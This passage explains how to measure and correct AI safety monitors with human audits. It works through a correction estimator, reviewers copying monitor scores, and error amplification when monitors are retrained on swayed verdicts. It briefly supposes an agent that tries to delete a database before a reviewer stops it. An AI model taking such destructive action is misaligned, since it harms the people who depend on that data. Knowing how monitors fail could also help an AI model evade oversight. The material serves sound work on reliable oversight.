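Another approach is to let the second monitor judge everything and use a few human labels to correct for its errors. This uses the earlier correction for estimating a base rate from the number of flags. Choi and colleagues tested this approach with language models judging one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the number of human labels needed to correct the judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly from a random sample. Under ideal conditions, using the judge required fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark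 and in none on the other.

Some of the judges that failed had seemed accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of the questions, so a judge could score well just by approving most answers. Running the judge on more questions wouldn't have solved this, because its error rates would still have been uncertain. The problem is worse in the Low tier, where nearly every case is harmless.

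Farahat uses a method that doesn't need the error rates. It starts with the machine's count and adds a correction from the human audit:

estimate = machine's count + weighted sum of (human verdict − machine's verdict).

Each verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless case, and the weights are again 1 ÷ (chance of selection). Suppose people read 245 of the second monitor's 980 flags and find one violation. Each of the 244 false flags subtracts 4 from the estimate, which falls from 980 to 4. If they also read 1,000 of the unflagged cases and find no violations, the estimate stays at 4. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 290 violations among the unflagged cases, so a low estimate is not a reason to stop reading those cases.

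This method works even when the machine's mistakes follow a pattern, provided that the human verdicts are right and every case had some chance of selection. How much it helps depends on the quality of the machine's labels. In Farahat's simulations, the weaker label made the estimates no more precise than the human audit alone when the sample was proportional. It helped only in choosing which cases people should read. With a better label, the standard deviation of the main estimate fell by 12% to 34%. In both cases, adding more machine labels eventually stopped helping, and only a larger human audit or a better label could reduce the remaining error.

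### When swayed verdicts become training data

All these methods fail if reviewers partly copy the monitor's scores. The swap test can measure how much they do. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier table judges 100 violations and 100 harmless cases, and software randomly marks half of each group High and the other half Low. She reports 55 of the 100 cases marked High (40 violations and 15 harmless) and 29 of the 100 marked Low (25 violations and 4 harmless).

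Someone who treats her verdicts as the truth and uses them to grade the labels will conclude that the labels detect violations better than chance. Of the 84 cases she called violations, 55 were marked High, an apparent catch rate of 65%. Of the 116 she called harmless, 45 were marked High, an apparent false alarm rate of 39%. The labels were random, so both true rates are 50%.

Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect when they graded GPT-4's labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and catch rate. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. The suggestions also raised the number of quotes labeled with one reason for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", from 4 to 19. If a monitor sways reviewers' verdicts, a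 team that uses those verdicts to count types of violation could likewise end up with a list of what the monitor tends to flag.

Training a new monitor on such verdicts can worsen the problem. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this with a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 48 hours. Whenever the model raised a false alarm, the simulation changed that patient's recorded outcome to match, and the next version learned from the altered records. Over repeated updates the model got worse, but its performance seemed stable or improved when measured against the recorded outcomes.

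The simulation mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a false record. Reviewers reject many false flags, so a monitor should deteriorate more slowly in practice. The simulation also suggests that some human corrections help more than others. The model deteriorated less when people corrected a random half of the false alarms than when a stricter threshold halved their number. The stricter threshold removed only mistakes near the cut-off, while random corrections also reached mistakes the model was confident about. This is another reason to include some cases with very high and very low scores in a blind sample.

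Hospitals often test a model silently before launch, without showing staff its predictions. A trial like this wouldn't reveal whether a monitor's scores sway reviewers, because the reviewers wouldn't see them. The operator therefore needs to keep checking after launch, using some verdicts from reviewers who never saw a score. The team should record whether the score was visible for each verdict. It can then exclude from training any verdicts the score may have swayed, and compare the monitor's results on verdicts made with and without the score. If the monitor does much better on verdicts from reviewers who saw its scores, those reviewers are probably copying some of its mistakes.

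An operator can make the opposite error by judging a monitor on the harm that follows its flags. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to a warning and prevent the drop, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A monitor's flag looks mistaken in the same way when a reviewer stops an agent before it deletes a database, so the record should include what the agent tried to do as well as the damage it caused.
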